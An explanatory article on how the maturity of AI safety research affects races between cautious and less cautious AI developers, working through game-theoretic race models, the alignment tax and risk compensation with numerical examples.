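# How the maturity of safety research shapes races between cautious and less cautious AI developers

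## Why the state of safety research matters to a race

An AI race is a competition between developers, usually companies but sometimes states, in which whoever gets ahead gains far more than those who come later. AI safety research is technical work to make AI systems behave as their developers intend and to check that they do. It takes time, money and computing power that a developer could otherwise spend on a more capable system. A cautious developer gives up more speed or performance than its rivals to lower the risk of disaster, which weakens its competitive position.

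How much a developer gains in a race by taking less care over safety depends on the maturity of safety research, meaning how cheaply, quickly and reliably existing knowledge lets a developer make a system of given capability safe and check that it is. If safety research is immature, a developer that refuses to build or release systems until they are safe has to slow down, and a less careful rival may overtake it. Mature research may let the same developer meet the same standard quickly and stay ahead.

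Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers a case in which designing, installing and testing a way to control an advanced AI takes six more months after the rest of the system works. In a close race, a team that does this work may lose the lead to a less careful developer, and with it the ability to influence what happens next. If many competitors are near the frontier, at least one of them will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. Bostrom argues that when developers publish their code and algorithms, followers catch up and the leader has less time for safety work. He still thinks developers should share safety techniques, as long as this does not give away too much else.

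### A six-month lead

A simple example shows how much time a careful leader has. The leader finishes building a system in month 0, and its follower will finish an equally capable one in month 6. The leader won't release its system until it has completed its safety work. The follower can either skip that work or wait for the leader to publish its method on release, then spend one month applying it.

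| Length of the leader's safety work | Leader releases | Rival releases if it skips the work | Rival releases if it copies the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months | Month 9 | Month 6 | Month 10 |
| Two months | Month 2 | Month 6 | Month 7 |

A leading developer can finish its safety work and stay ahead of a rival that skips it only if the work takes less time than its lead. For example, a developer with a six-month lead would still be four months ahead after two months of safety work, but three months behind after nine.

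A rival that could have released in month 6 delays its release by four months if it waits to copy the nine-month method, but by only one month if it waits to copy the two-month method. A rival with a mild concern for safety might well accept the one-month delay and refuse the four-month one. Publishing also reduces the leader's advantage, and reduces it more when the method took longer to develop. If the rival had to do all the safety work itself, it would release six months after the leader in either case. Publication cuts that gap to one month for the nine-month method and to five months for the two-month method.

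These calculations assume that safety work starts only when the system is complete. Safety work that a developer can do while building the system does not add to the delay. A leader may also keep training its next system while it tests the current one, so that a rival releases first but the leader keeps its lead in capability. The rival's speed may also depend on what the leader does, which a fixed timeline cannot represent.

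A careful leader can also stay ahead without preventing a disaster. A rival that skips safety work releases an unsafe system in month 6 whether the leader's safety work takes nine months or two. If it takes two, the leader's safe system is the most capable one available for four months. Bostrom hoped that a frontrunner with enough time might bring about global coordination to stop others from launching more dangerous systems. Without such coordination, or a rival willing to copy the leader's safety work, the leader's success only postpones the danger.

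### Price, time, tests and limits

Maturity can be measured in months of delay, but it is more commonly measured by what developers give up for safety. In a 2019 talk, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an "alignment tax", which Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* quotes him as calling "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an earlier writer on the dangers of AI. The closely related term "safety tax" covers the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safe, compared with an equally capable system built without that care. Two Alignment Forum contributors, markovial and Dakara, describe the extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With the maximum tax, aligning a system removes all of its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit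 from AI at all.

According to *Alignment tax*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, through persuasion or agreements among them. The other is to reduce it through technical research. The claim about mature safety research concerns the second, although a lower tax also makes developers easier to persuade.

When researchers began to study the safety tax, opinions about its size differed enormously. In *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda for what was then a new field, the political scientist Allan Dafoe sorted these opinions into three bands. Optimists thought developers could reliably prevent catastrophe for 1–10% of the cost of building a system. The middle view put the figure at 10–100%, and pessimists put it above 100%, perhaps far above. These bands describe what people believed and are not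 estimates of the cost. Dafoe asked researchers to work out the "safety production function", meaning how inputs such as money, talent, computing power and testing time turn into safety. He thought the world could probably manage without radical new institutions if the trade-off between safety and performance was modest.

The price can also change as systems grow more capable. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, wrote this as a formula:

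s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, X is the computing power it uses for safety, and p is the performance of its system. A is the productivity of that computing power, α is the rate at which adding more helps, and θ is how steeply safety falls as performance rises. Suppose θ is 1 and a developer starts with odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. If it doubles performance without adding safety computing, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. With α at 0.5, it must quadruple its safety computing to get back to 90%. If θ is zero, added performance does no harm, and if θ is negative, added performance makes safety easier. Jensen and colleagues suggest that this may happen where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars. "Better safety research" could thus mean a higher A, a higher α or a lower θ, and these need not have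 the same effect on a race.

Money cannot always buy the time that safety work needs. Some of that work may depend on details of the finished system, as in Bostrom's example, and adding staff does not speed up every test. One view in Dafoe's agenda is that safety would be manageable with two years to work on it once the system exists, and almost impossible without them. Someone who holds that view may still expect the monetary cost to be quite low.

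A developer can be sure of meeting its own safety standard only if it can test whether its system does. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warned that measuring the safety of AI systems might prove extremely difficult even for people who understand the technical details. Bostrom added that developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its capability, because they get more objective feedback about capability.

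Poor tests can delay a careful developer even when its system is safe. Suppose the developer thinks a new system has a 20% chance of being unsafe and will release it only if that chance falls below 2%. One test passes 95% of safe systems but also 40% of unsafe ones. If the system passes, the chance that it is unsafe is still 9.5%, so the developer must wait. If the system instead passes a better test, which passes 95% of safe systems but only 5% of unsafe ones, the chance falls to 1.3% and the developer can release it. Less careful rivals may treat the weaker test as good enough.

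Finally, safety methods may work only up to a certain level of capability. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this limit as a safety threshold, the highest capability that current safety knowledge can handle without risk of disaster. The threshold rises at a steady rate, but more slowly than developers can advance at full speed. There is no risk while the most capable system stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can happen at any time, and the danger stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A developer near the threshold therefore needs to know how soon safety research will raise it, and a more efficient version of an existing method does not help.

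A field can be mature in one of these respects and immature in another. A safeguard might cost almost nothing and take a day to install, yet fail on the next generation of systems. Or it might work perfectly, but no test exists that could show a careful developer that it does.

### Why both sides may cut safety

So far the rival's behaviour has been fixed in advance. Game theory deals with cases where each side chooses based on what the other may do. A game-theoretic model specifies the players, the choices open to them and a number, called a payoff, for how good each outcome is for each player.

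In a simple example, two evenly matched developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 10, and the loser gets nothing. Each can do its safety work or cut it. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one cuts its safety work, it is certain to win. If the winner has cut its safety work, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. The table gives the expected payoffs, with A's first.

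| | B does the safety work | B cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| **A does the safety work** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **A cuts it** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B does the work, A can expect 5 by doing the same and 8 by cutting. If B cuts, A can expect 0 by doing the work and 4 by cutting. So A does better by cutting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cut, and each expects 4. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Each developer would expect 5 if neither cut, but that outcome is not an equilibrium, because either could gain by cutting.

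Now suppose that safety research has matured enough that safety work barely slows anyone down. A developer that cuts this work against a careful rival comes first 55% of the time instead of always. Its expected payoff is 0.55 × 0.8 × 10, or 4.4, which is less than the 5 it would get by staying careful. Against a rival that cuts the work, a careful developer expects 4.5, which is more than the 4 it would get by cutting it too. The only equilibrium is now for both to do the work. With these payoffs, doing the work is the better choice against any rival if a developer that cuts it beats a careful one less than 60% of the time, and cutting it is the better choice if that figure is above 62.5%.

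That result assumes the danger from cutting corners stays at 20%. If better research also made careless systems safer and lowered the danger to 5%, a developer that cut corners alone would have an expected payoff of about 5.2 and would again be tempted to do it.

Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI at the time, used a general version of this table to find what makes cooperation likelier. They listed trust that the other side will cooperate, larger gains when everyone is careful, smaller losses for a developer that is careful alone, smaller gains for one that cuts corners alone, and larger losses when everyone cuts corners. Cheap and quick safety work directly affects the payoffs when only one developer is careful, because it shrinks the other's head start. Trust matters once the payoffs are less harsh. In the original table, where a lone corner-cutter always wins, no amount of trust makes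 care the better choice if second place is worth nothing. If second place is worth 7 when no disaster happens, care is the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is more than about 71% likely to be careful.

The argument that competition drives safety down, which Askell and colleagues took from a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, depends on a large reward for being first. They conceded that AI may not offer one. Late entrants to a market can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that they often do better. Drug companies gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not compete by cutting safety, most plausibly because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the seller. Askell and colleagues also thought that modelling the race as a game played only once makes the problem look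 worse than it is, since companies that meet repeatedly can build trust and retaliate against a rival that breaks it. But they can retaliate only if they notice that a rival has broken its word, and they may not be able to tell.

It is also not settled that a small lead is more dangerous than a large one. Dafoe called this proposition plausible and important but asked whether it was robust. He pointed to a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which a technology race is fiercest when the competitors are far apart.

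### What different kinds of evidence can show

A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions. Jensen and colleagues, for example, assume that performance rises as a fixed power of the computing power spent on it, and that a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Their equations can't show whether real companies face such odds. But one well-built model is enough to refute a general claim, such as that better safety research must always make a race safer, and a set of models can show which quantities determine whether it does.

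Experiments with people and language models test a different question, whether players behave as the theory predicts when an experimenter sets the payoffs. It is still an assumption that those payoffs resemble the ones companies face.

Researchers can measure the safety tax on current systems, but only for methods that already exist and models they can test. These measurements don't show how long it will take to invent missing methods. The subtraction in the timeline also requires estimates of lead time, which outsiders mostly have to base on released systems, although companies often have stronger ones internally.

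The conduct of AI companies is the most direct evidence on this question, but it is also the hardest to interpret. A company that delays a release may be waiting for safety work, computing power, or a better time to sell. Public statements are even weaker evidence. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, but his statement does not show what Anthropic would do if a rival pressed ahead.

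## How the price of safety limits a careful leader in one-shot models

In the contest between A and B, neither developer had a lead, and each could only do its safety work or cut it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which one developer is ahead and each decides how much safety to have. The model is one-shot, meaning each developer makes this choice once and cannot change it later.

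Several teams race to build the first advanced AI. Each has a capability c, which represents how quickly it could finish without precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' safety levels don't affect this risk, because the race ends when the winner finishes.

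A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only with safety below s − Δ, because it has to make up the whole lead by cutting precautions. Its expected payoff from overtaking is therefore just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

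s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e.

The follower stops contesting the race when the leader's safety is no higher than the lead divided by enmity (Δ/e). The leader wants as much safety as possible without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. When both sides choose at the same time, less safe equilibria can also exist, so Δ/e is best understood as the most safety a leader can choose and still win.

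This formula includes the follower's enmity but not the leader's fear of disaster, so a leader's greater worry does not let it adopt any more safety.

### What cheaper safety buys

In the original model, a unit of safety always costs one point of score. More mature safety research would lower that price. If a unit costs k points, the score becomes c − ks, the follower needs safety below s − Δ/k to overtake, and the same comparison gives

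affordable safety = min(1, Δ/(k × e)).

This is the original model on a different scale. Dividing every score by k leaves the order of the teams unchanged and gives c/k − s. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, so halving k has the same effect as doubling μ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) similarly interprets μ as the difficulty of developing the AI relative to that of making it fully safe. Armstrong and colleagues found that a higher μ lowers the average risk of disaster, whatever the teams know about each other. They thought that the technology mostly determines μ, and that the best available option was to steer research towards approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks.

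The table shows the most safety that a leader can afford with a lead of 0.3.

| Price of safety (k) | Follower's enmity 0.3 | Follower's enmity 0.6 | Follower's enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

With an enmity of 0.6, halving the price of safety from 2 to 1 lowers the risk of disaster from 75% to 50%, and halving it again removes the risk. At a price of 1, the follower could overtake a leader with safety of 0.5 only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. The follower gains nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win is worth (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2 to it.

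Halving the follower's enmity improves safety as much as halving the price of safety. Bova and colleagues studied one way to lower enmity, a "windfall clause", in which developers promise to give away much of any extremely large profit from AI. Losing the race then matters less, because the winner keeps less. Suppose the winner gives away half the prize, and developers value that half 80% as much as if they had kept it themselves. By their formula, an enmity of 0.6 falls to an effective 0.33. At a price of 1, the leader in the table could then maintain safety of 0.9 instead of 0.5.

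If the teams are exactly tied, neither has a lead that would let it take precautions and still be sure of winning, at any price of safety above zero. Whatever level of safety both choose, either can win by going slightly lower. The other then has the same reason to undercut it, and this continues until neither takes any precautions. Lowering the price of safety doesn't help, because even the smallest cut in safety still decides the race.

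This result depends on the teams knowing that they are tied. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning only a little. Armstrong and colleagues show that each of n teams then chooses safety of μ/(ken), where k is the price of safety. For two teams with an enmity of 0.6 and capabilities between 0 and 0.6, halving the price from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk of disaster more when they know nothing about capabilities (from 50% to zero) than when they know every team's capability (from 67% to 42% on average).

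Later models have cast doubt on Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that more information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also compares unknown, private and public capabilities. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners on safety almost guarantees victory.

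### A leader that insists on full safety

The leader in this model gives up safety when necessary to stay ahead. A developer that refused to release anything until it was completely safe would set s at 1, whatever its rivals did. Armstrong and colleagues do not examine this case, but their payoffs show how a follower that knew of the refusal would respond.

With a lead of 0.3, an enmity of 0.6 and a price of 1, the follower would overtake with safety just under 0.7. It would prefer this to letting the leader win, which would give it a payoff of 0.4. The careful leader loses the race, but the risk of disaster is about 30%, compared with 50% if it had compromised on safety to stay ahead. The leader would prefer this outcome only if its own enmity were below about 0.29.

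Lowering the price of safety at first makes this race more dangerous. At a price of 2, the follower can overtake with safety of about 0.85, so the risk is 15%. At 0.6, it has to cut its safety to about 0.5, and the risk is 50%. When the price is low, dropping a precaution saves little time, so the follower has to drop more precautions to make up the same lead. It gives up only when the price falls to 0.5, and the risk then drops to zero.

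These figures assume that the follower knows exactly how far it must cut safety and cuts no further. A follower that had to guess might cut far more, so the example doesn't show that losing is safe. It does show that a moderate fall in the price of safety can fail to protect an uncompromising leader, while a larger fall protects it completely.

### When safety gets harder as performance rises

Armstrong and colleagues take each team's capability as given, and in their model the price of safety is the same for weak and strong systems. Jensen and colleagues let developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Their formula for safety, set out earlier, includes θ, which measures how steeply safety falls as performance rises. Performance follows a similar formula:

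p = B · Y^β

Here Y is the computing power a developer uses for performance, B is how productive that computing power is, and β is the rate at which adding more helps. Developers also pay for the computing power they use and suffer a loss if there is a disaster.

The equations were too complicated to solve exactly, so Jensen and colleagues used a computer to adjust each developer's spending in response to the others' spending until no developer could gain by changing its own. They tested their claims at many combinations of parameters but did not prove them.

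Whether safety keeps up with performance depends on θ. If a developer doubles the computing power it uses for both, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ), where α is the rate at which extra safety computing helps. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 9 to 1. If θ is 0.5, doubling both improves the odds to about 10.7 to 1. If θ is 2, the odds worsen to about 6.4 to 1, and the developer must keep raising the share of computing it devotes to safety to stop them from falling as it scales up.

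When developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. Above that value, developers respond to the higher price by cutting performance enough to more than offset their lower spending on safety. Below it, cheaper computing power makes the race safer. Safety research that lowered θ could therefore change whether expensive computing power makes the race safer or more dangerous.

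Jensen and colleagues then asked which developer a government should help if it could subsidise computing power for one. A large enough subsidy can bring the risk as close to zero as the government likes, because the other developers become practically unable to compete and the favoured one can concentrate on safety. This assumes that developers value performance only as a means of winning. A developer that wanted better systems for their own sake might spend the subsidy on performance instead.

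A modest subsidy is less reliable, and its effect depends on who can cause a disaster. Suppose one developer gets more performance than its rival from the same computing power. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the stronger developer is better than subsidizing the weaker one whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case where performance makes safety harder. If either developer can cause one, subsidizing the stronger is still better when θ is high, because both developers are then reluctant to spend on safety and a bigger lead relieves the pressure on the stronger one. When θ is low, both are willing to spend on safety, and widening the gap mainly pushes the weaker developer to cut back on it. In one example with a very high θ, no subsidy was safest.

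*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary for general readers, adds that a small lead can be especially dangerous because the follower may find it worthwhile to cut safety to catch up. In the Armstrong model with public information, by contrast, a small lead is always better than a tie. The difference matters for a careful developer that has just moved ahead, since its slight lead could make its rival more reckless.

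Helping the more cautious developer is not always safer. Jensen and colleagues first define the cautious developer as the one that thinks computing power spent on safety achieves little, while its rival thinks it achieves a lot. They therefore disagree about how mature safety research is. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the cautious developer is safer when the rival is confident enough that safety is easy, but subsidising the rival can be safer when their beliefs are closer. If every developer can cause a disaster, even a large difference in beliefs does not guarantee that subsidising the cautious one is safer.

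Jensen and colleagues also defined caution as expecting a greater loss from a disaster. Under many parameter values, subsidising the less cautious developer was then better. If the cautious developer gets the subsidy, its rival cuts corners to keep up, and the cautious developer may not be able to make up for the added danger. Subsidising the less cautious developer instead reduces its pressure to cut corners, and its careful rival won't sacrifice much safety to compete. These developers all still want to win, and Jensen and colleagues note that the result would not apply to one that cared only about safety.

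### More rivals, and less careful ones

Even when safety takes fewer resources, developers still face pressure to move fast, and that pressure depends on how many rivals they have. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

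They also identify a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, yet firms race anyway. Dziuda explains why in an account of the work published by UChicago Harris (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita teach. A firm that stays out would still suffer from a disaster that a rival caused, so it may as well try to win.

For example, suppose the firm that wins the race to AGI gains 10 if the AGI is safe, everyone loses 20 if it isn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Winning the race has an expected value of −5. Losing the race has an expected value of −10, because the loser faces the same risk of disaster but has no chance of the prize. A firm that expects someone to build AGI therefore prefers to build it first.

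*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a related effect in decisions about when to deploy AGI. The loss from a catastrophe enters every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the comparison that determines the timing. If the loss from a disaster were 200 instead of 20 in the example, winning would be worth −95 and losing −100, so winning would still be better by 5. The loss cancels completely only if a disaster is equally likely whoever wins. A developer that could make its system much safer than its rival's would have a further reason to stay in the race, and a reason to spend on safety.

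In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety changes at the critical size. With few competitors, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. A firm may also gain by credibly promising to move slowly, since its rivals should respond by slowing down too. A careful leader that can prove it is going slower may therefore take some pressure off its rivals, whereas in a fixed timeline going slower only gives them time to catch up.

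Caution helps much less if a single careless rival can cause a disaster for everyone. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same three economists, examines this case. Players choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but if any player goes past an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The players may differ in how much they value winning compared with avoiding catastrophe, but they all choose the same restrictions in any equilibrium where they don't choose at random.

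The danger depends only on the loosest restrictions any player adopts. A player with tighter restrictions could relax them to match the loosest and gain power without adding any risk, so no player would stay more careful than the rest. Whether a given level of restriction can last depends entirely on the most reckless player, who has the most to gain by loosening restrictions further.

In Polborn's example, risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. The chance of winning depends on each player's power raised to an exponent, and a higher exponent makes an advantage in power more decisive. With two players and an exponent of 3, a player with 10% more power wins about 57% of the time. With an exponent of 30, that player wins about 95% of the time. If both players think winning is a tenth as good as catastrophe is bad, the least risky equilibrium has a 6.7% chance of catastrophe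 with an exponent of 3 and a 42% chance with an exponent of 30.

Suppose one of the two players is far more careful and values winning at only a hundredth. With an exponent of 3, the risk would be about 0.7% if it faced someone equally careful. Against the less careful player the risk is 6.7%, the same as if the careful player valued winning as much as its rival does.

Safety research could still help by letting developers tighten restrictions while losing less power, which would have the same effect as lowering the exponent. Polborn assumes that looser restrictions cost nothing in themselves. He notes that if players instead had to pay for a more powerful technology, a player with much less interest in winning might stay behind the others. Its restraint would still not lower the risk the others created.

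The models differ on whether more competitors increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams increase it, except in some cases where each team knows only its own capability. In Polborn's model, two players are usually the worst case. With an exponent of 3, the risk falls from 6.7% with two equal players to 4.5% with five. When there are more players, a slight loosening of restrictions is less likely to change who wins, while a catastrophe remains about as bad for each player. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the opposite result in a model where firms share a fixed pool of resources. Whether a careful leader is better off with one rival or several therefore depends on the model.

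### Cheap safety and mistrust

A simpler model shows how the price of safety can remove the temptation to race but not the fear of a rival. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, models two countries that each choose normal or accelerated development. Accelerating means giving less priority to reducing risk. The first country to build AGI receives A and the second receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

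Let x be the chance that a country developing normally comes first when the other accelerates, which Abraham and colleagues assume is below 50%. A country gains by accelerating against a rival that doesn't if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When this condition holds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, like the original contest between A and B. When c is larger than the left-hand side, it is a coordination game, in which neither developer wants to change if both develop normally or if both accelerate.

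The price of safety enters the model through x, the chance that a careful country beats a rival that accelerates. Suppose winning is worth 10 (A), losing is worth 2 (B), and accelerating has a cost of 2 (c). If caution slows a country so much that it wins only 10% of the time, its rival raises its own expected gain from the race by 3.2 by accelerating, which is more than the cost. If safety work barely slows anyone down and the careful country wins 40% of the time, the rival gains only 0.8. Because this is less than the cost, the dilemma becomes a coordination game in which mutual caution can last.

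Mutual acceleration can also last as long as safety work slows a country down at all, even slightly. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will face the full danger anyway, so it gains nothing by holding back. In the earlier table of A and B, care was the better choice even against a careless rival when safety work caused little delay, because a careful developer that won the race avoided the disaster. In the RAND model, one careless country exposes both to the full danger, whoever wins. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification, which lets each country check that the other is keeping its word.

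As in the contest between A and B, research that also made careless development less dangerous could bring the temptation back. This is a form of risk compensation. In the second example, c would only have to fall from 2 to below 0.8 for this to happen.

### What choosing once leaves out

In a one-shot model, nobody can respond to what a rival has done. Abraham and colleagues also studied a version in which two countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. Normal development can then last even when the one-shot game would be a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that accelerates may provoke its rival into accelerating permanently. This threat works best if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and both countries do better in the meantime when both are cautious than when both accelerate. It deters least near the end of the race, when AGI is likely to arrive in the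 next round.

One-shot models also leave out the order in which developers release their systems. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms deploy AI under safety risk. A first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, and is more likely to do so when their technologies are similar. But firms may instead wait to learn from what happens to their rivals, in which case too few may enter the market. In the Armstrong model, a follower can only overtake or give up, so it never gains by letting the leader test the technology first.

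The price of safety also stays the same throughout a one-shot race. A leader can choose how much safety to aim for, but it cannot slow down for a year while research lowers the price, or use part of its lead to do such research. A developer with a small lead and immature safety methods may care more about how fast the price is falling than about its current level. Studying when a leader would slow down requires a model in which waiting is possible.

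## When better safety research leads developers to take more risk

In most one-shot models, a careful leader benefits when safety takes fewer resources, because its rivals gain less by skimping on it. But a developer can also use a better safety method to build a more dangerous system. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because an activity has become safer. This can cancel some or all of the benefit of safety research, or even increase the total risk.

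A possible example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers. The method makes models more reliable, which may have made some companies willing to release more capable models than they would otherwise have risked.

### One developer without rivals

Risk compensation doesn't require a race. Suppose a single developer chooses how capable a system to build (C) after other people have done a certain amount of safety research (S). Its chance of avoiding disaster is

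survival = exp(−C/S).

Survival is certain if the developer builds nothing, and it becomes less likely as capability rises. If S doubles, the developer can double capability without adding any risk. A disaster is worth 0 to the developer. If there is no disaster, its payoff is C + k, where k is how much better it considers life without the new AI than a disaster. Its expected payoff is therefore

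exp(−C/S) × (C + k).

Adding capability raises the payoff from survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer stops when these rates are equal, at C = S − k, or builds nothing if S is less than k. If it builds, its chance of survival is exp(−(1 − k/S)). The table shows the results when k is 1.

| Safety research (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if C had stayed as in the row above |
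|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | – |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |

More safety research makes disaster more likely in every row. The developer is still better off by its own standards, since its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.2 and then 1.9 as S goes from 1 to 2 to 4. But other people may be worse off. If someone gains just as much from AI but values life without it at 10, their expected payoff falls from 10 to 6.7 and then 6.1.

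Whether safety research raises or lowers the chance of survival depends on k. If the developer considers life without the new AI as bad as a disaster, k is 0 and the chance of survival is 37% however much safety research there is. If it considers life without the AI even worse than a disaster, k is negative and safety research makes survival more likely. Competition can lower k, because a developer that builds nothing may have to live with a rival's victory. A developer with high enmity has less to lose by taking risks, so it is less cautious to begin with and safety research has less room to reduce its caution.

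### What the result depends on

This result does not depend on one exact formula for survival. If survival is instead 1 − C²/S, the first small steps in capability add almost no danger. With k at 1, the developer's chance of survival still falls from 89% to 80% to 75% as S rises from 1 to 5 to 16.

In both formulas, safety research lets the developer reach a higher capability at the same risk. A method that works only on weaker systems can reduce the risk instead. With S at 2, the developer in the table builds a system with a capability of 1 and has a 61% chance of survival. Suppose a new method doubles S for systems up to that capability but does nothing for stronger ones. The developer still does best by building the same system, and the developer's chance of survival rises to 78%. A safety method that fails on the next generation of systems is a sign of immature research, but here that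 limit keeps the developer from trading the added safety for more capability.

If safety research arrives after a developer has decided how capable its system will be, the research can only help. In practice, developers need time to respond by building more capable systems, so a new method may lower the risk for a while before those systems raise it again. Outside research can also lead a developer to do less safety work of its own, which would cancel some of the benefit even if capability stayed the same.

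The developer may also misjudge how much a new method helps. Suppose it believes that S has risen from 2 to 4, when S has risen only to 2.5. If the developer then raises capability from 1 to 3, its chance of survival falls from 61% to 30%, not to the 47% it expected. Better tests of the method would therefore make it less dangerous, even without improving it.

The most important assumption is that the developer can always gain more by building a more capable system. If capability cannot usefully go above 3, the developer reaches that limit when S is 4, and further safety research no longer leads it to increase capability. Safety research then makes disaster more likely only until S reaches 4. After that, the developer's chance of survival rises from 47% to 69% when S is 8 and 83% when S is 16.

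Aviation probably followed a similar course. If aeroplanes still crashed as often per flight as the earliest ones, hardly anyone would fly and there would be few crashes in total. Aeroplanes had to become fairly safe before many people would fly. After that, passengers had little to gain from more reckless flying, and further improvements made each flight much safer.

### Evidence from drivers

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies, including some of driving, found little or no such risk compensation. The evidence is stronger for NASCAR, an American stock-car racing series, where Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010) found that drivers took more risks as their cars became safer.

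The difference could arise because commuters gain little from taking risks. Driving recklessly saves a commuter a few minutes, while going slightly faster may win a racing driver the race. Without the danger, a racing driver would speed up more than a commuter would, so safety equipment can change the racing driver's behaviour more. Companies in a close AI race may resemble racing drivers in this respect.

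Studies of ordinary driving may also miss slow responses, because drivers need time to notice that cars have become safer and change their habits, and governments may raise speed limits years later. It would be just as hard to show that a particular safety paper had no effect on what AI companies later chose to build.

### When a rival is close behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that can use a new technology before they fully understand it. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level each period. It can wait or "implement" the technology, which means building a version and trying to use it to gain a decisive advantage. Full implementation uses the most powerful version the state knows how to build. Partial implementation uses a weaker version that it understands better.

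A more powerful version is more likely to win the race, but it is also more likely to cause a disaster for both sides unless the state has reached level 3, where it has mastered the technology and causes no disasters. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, and both sides get −1 if there is a disaster. These are the Armstrong model's payoffs with 1 subtracted from each.

In one example, the leader is at level 2, the follower is at level 1 and enmity is 0.3. A partial attempt has a 5% risk of disaster. Stafford and colleagues varied the risk of a full attempt and found that behaviour switches at about 17% and 20%. The table's last column is calculated from the example's other settings: a state has a 25% chance of moving up a level in each period, an attempt with the weakest version has no effect half the time, and an attempt with the stronger version has no effect 5% of the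 time.

| Risk of a full attempt | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and implement partially if the follower catches up | 4% |
| 18% | The leader implements partially and the follower waits, but both implement fully if the follower catches up | 9% |
| 16% | Both implement fully at every stage | 17% |
| 10% | Both implement fully at every stage | 11% |
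| 6% | Both implement fully at every stage | 6% |

Lowering the risk of a full attempt from 22% to 16% makes the whole race about four times as dangerous. Even at 6%, the race is more dangerous than at 22%. These are best-case figures, because Stafford and colleagues chose the lowest-risk equilibrium whenever there was more than one.

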